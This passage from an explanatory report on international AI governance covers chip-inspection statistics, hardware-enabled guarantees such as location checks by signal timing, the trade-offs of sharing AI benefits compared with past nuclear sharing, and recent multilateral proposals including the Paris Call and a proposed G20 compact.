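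Large violations would be hard to hide from random inspections. If a country declared a million chips and used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one chip used in the run. But inspectors would miss undeclared chips, such as those smuggled into China. A limit on the computing used in a run would also need constant revision. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a run just under the limit could match the ability of one that would originally have needed nine times as much computing.

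Hardware-enabled guarantees would build some of the checks into the chips. A protected part of the chip could record how the chip is used, or stop it from joining a cluster above a certain size without a licence. It could also help show where the chip is. If a chip replies to a signal from a trusted computer within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that computer, because the signal can't travel faster than light.

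The main obstacle is that the chip's owner has to trust whoever designed it. A device that can enforce a treaty might also spy on the owner or shut down the chip in a crisis. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips it sold in China had back doors, which Nvidia denied. Guarantees on American chips would also cover less of China's computing power as China builds its own chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, AsiaOne reported. An agreement between equals would probably need a design that engineers from both countries could examine. Nobody has yet shown that such a device could withstand tampering by a determined government that had the chip in its own laboratory.

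Even a perfect count of chips would miss discoveries such as the encryption weaknesses of 2026. Governments could reduce the fear of such discoveries by telling each other about flaws that affect both, so that each could repair its own systems, but they would then lose any chance to exploit those flaws. Inspections that a state accepted under threat of sabotage, as in MAIM, would begin amid suspicion.

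### Sharing the benefits

A state that is falling behind may also want a share of AI's benefits. The leading countries could offer medicines, revenue, computing time or access to their best models. In the earlier example, this would make peace worth more to the declining state, as long as it believed the offer would last.

Access to AI over the internet leaves the recipient dependent on the state it fears. Chips or models in the recipient's own data centres are much harder to take back, so they do more to calm its fear of domination. But the supplier can't easily stop the recipient from using them for cyberattacks or weapons research, or from passing them on.

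Sharing nuclear technology posed a similar dilemma. From the 1950s, the United States and other suppliers offered reactors and training for peaceful purposes, and the NPT later made such help part of the bargain with states that gave up the bomb. The exchange probably helped persuade many governments to join. But India, which never joined, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a promise of peaceful use.

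Wider access also makes theft or misuse more likely. If each state with a dangerous model had a 1% chance per year of losing it to thieves or misusing it, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 3% with three such states and 18% with twenty. The real risks would differ from state to state. Whether wider access is worth it depends on how likely the excluded states are to act rashly, and nobody can measure that either.

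Sharing a new vaccine or a repair for a software flaw avoids most of the problem, because it helps the recipient without handing over the model that produced it. This would suit a small state that mainly fears being left poor and exposed. It would do much less for China, which worries about losing military and economic power to the United States and is unlikely to accept medicines in exchange for staying behind. Washington is also moving away from sharing access. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's use of advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad.

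### Proposals with more countries

Other governments have begun to seek wider agreements. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the agreement sets no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Its main use in a crisis might be that the companies, which are likely to learn of an accident first, have already promised to report it. But neither the United States nor China signed, so an alert might not reach the government that suspects an attack.

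In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out Britain's plan to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight and the disclosure of incidents. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, so an agreement there could help rivals that the Paris Call leaves out to warn each other. Pakistan, North Korea and Israel are not members of the G20.

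The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants all countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Overseers with their own investigators could help a state such as Pakistan find out who had broken into its networks, so that it would not have to rely on American or Chinese evidence. The investigators would need to reach an answer within days to make a difference in a crisis.
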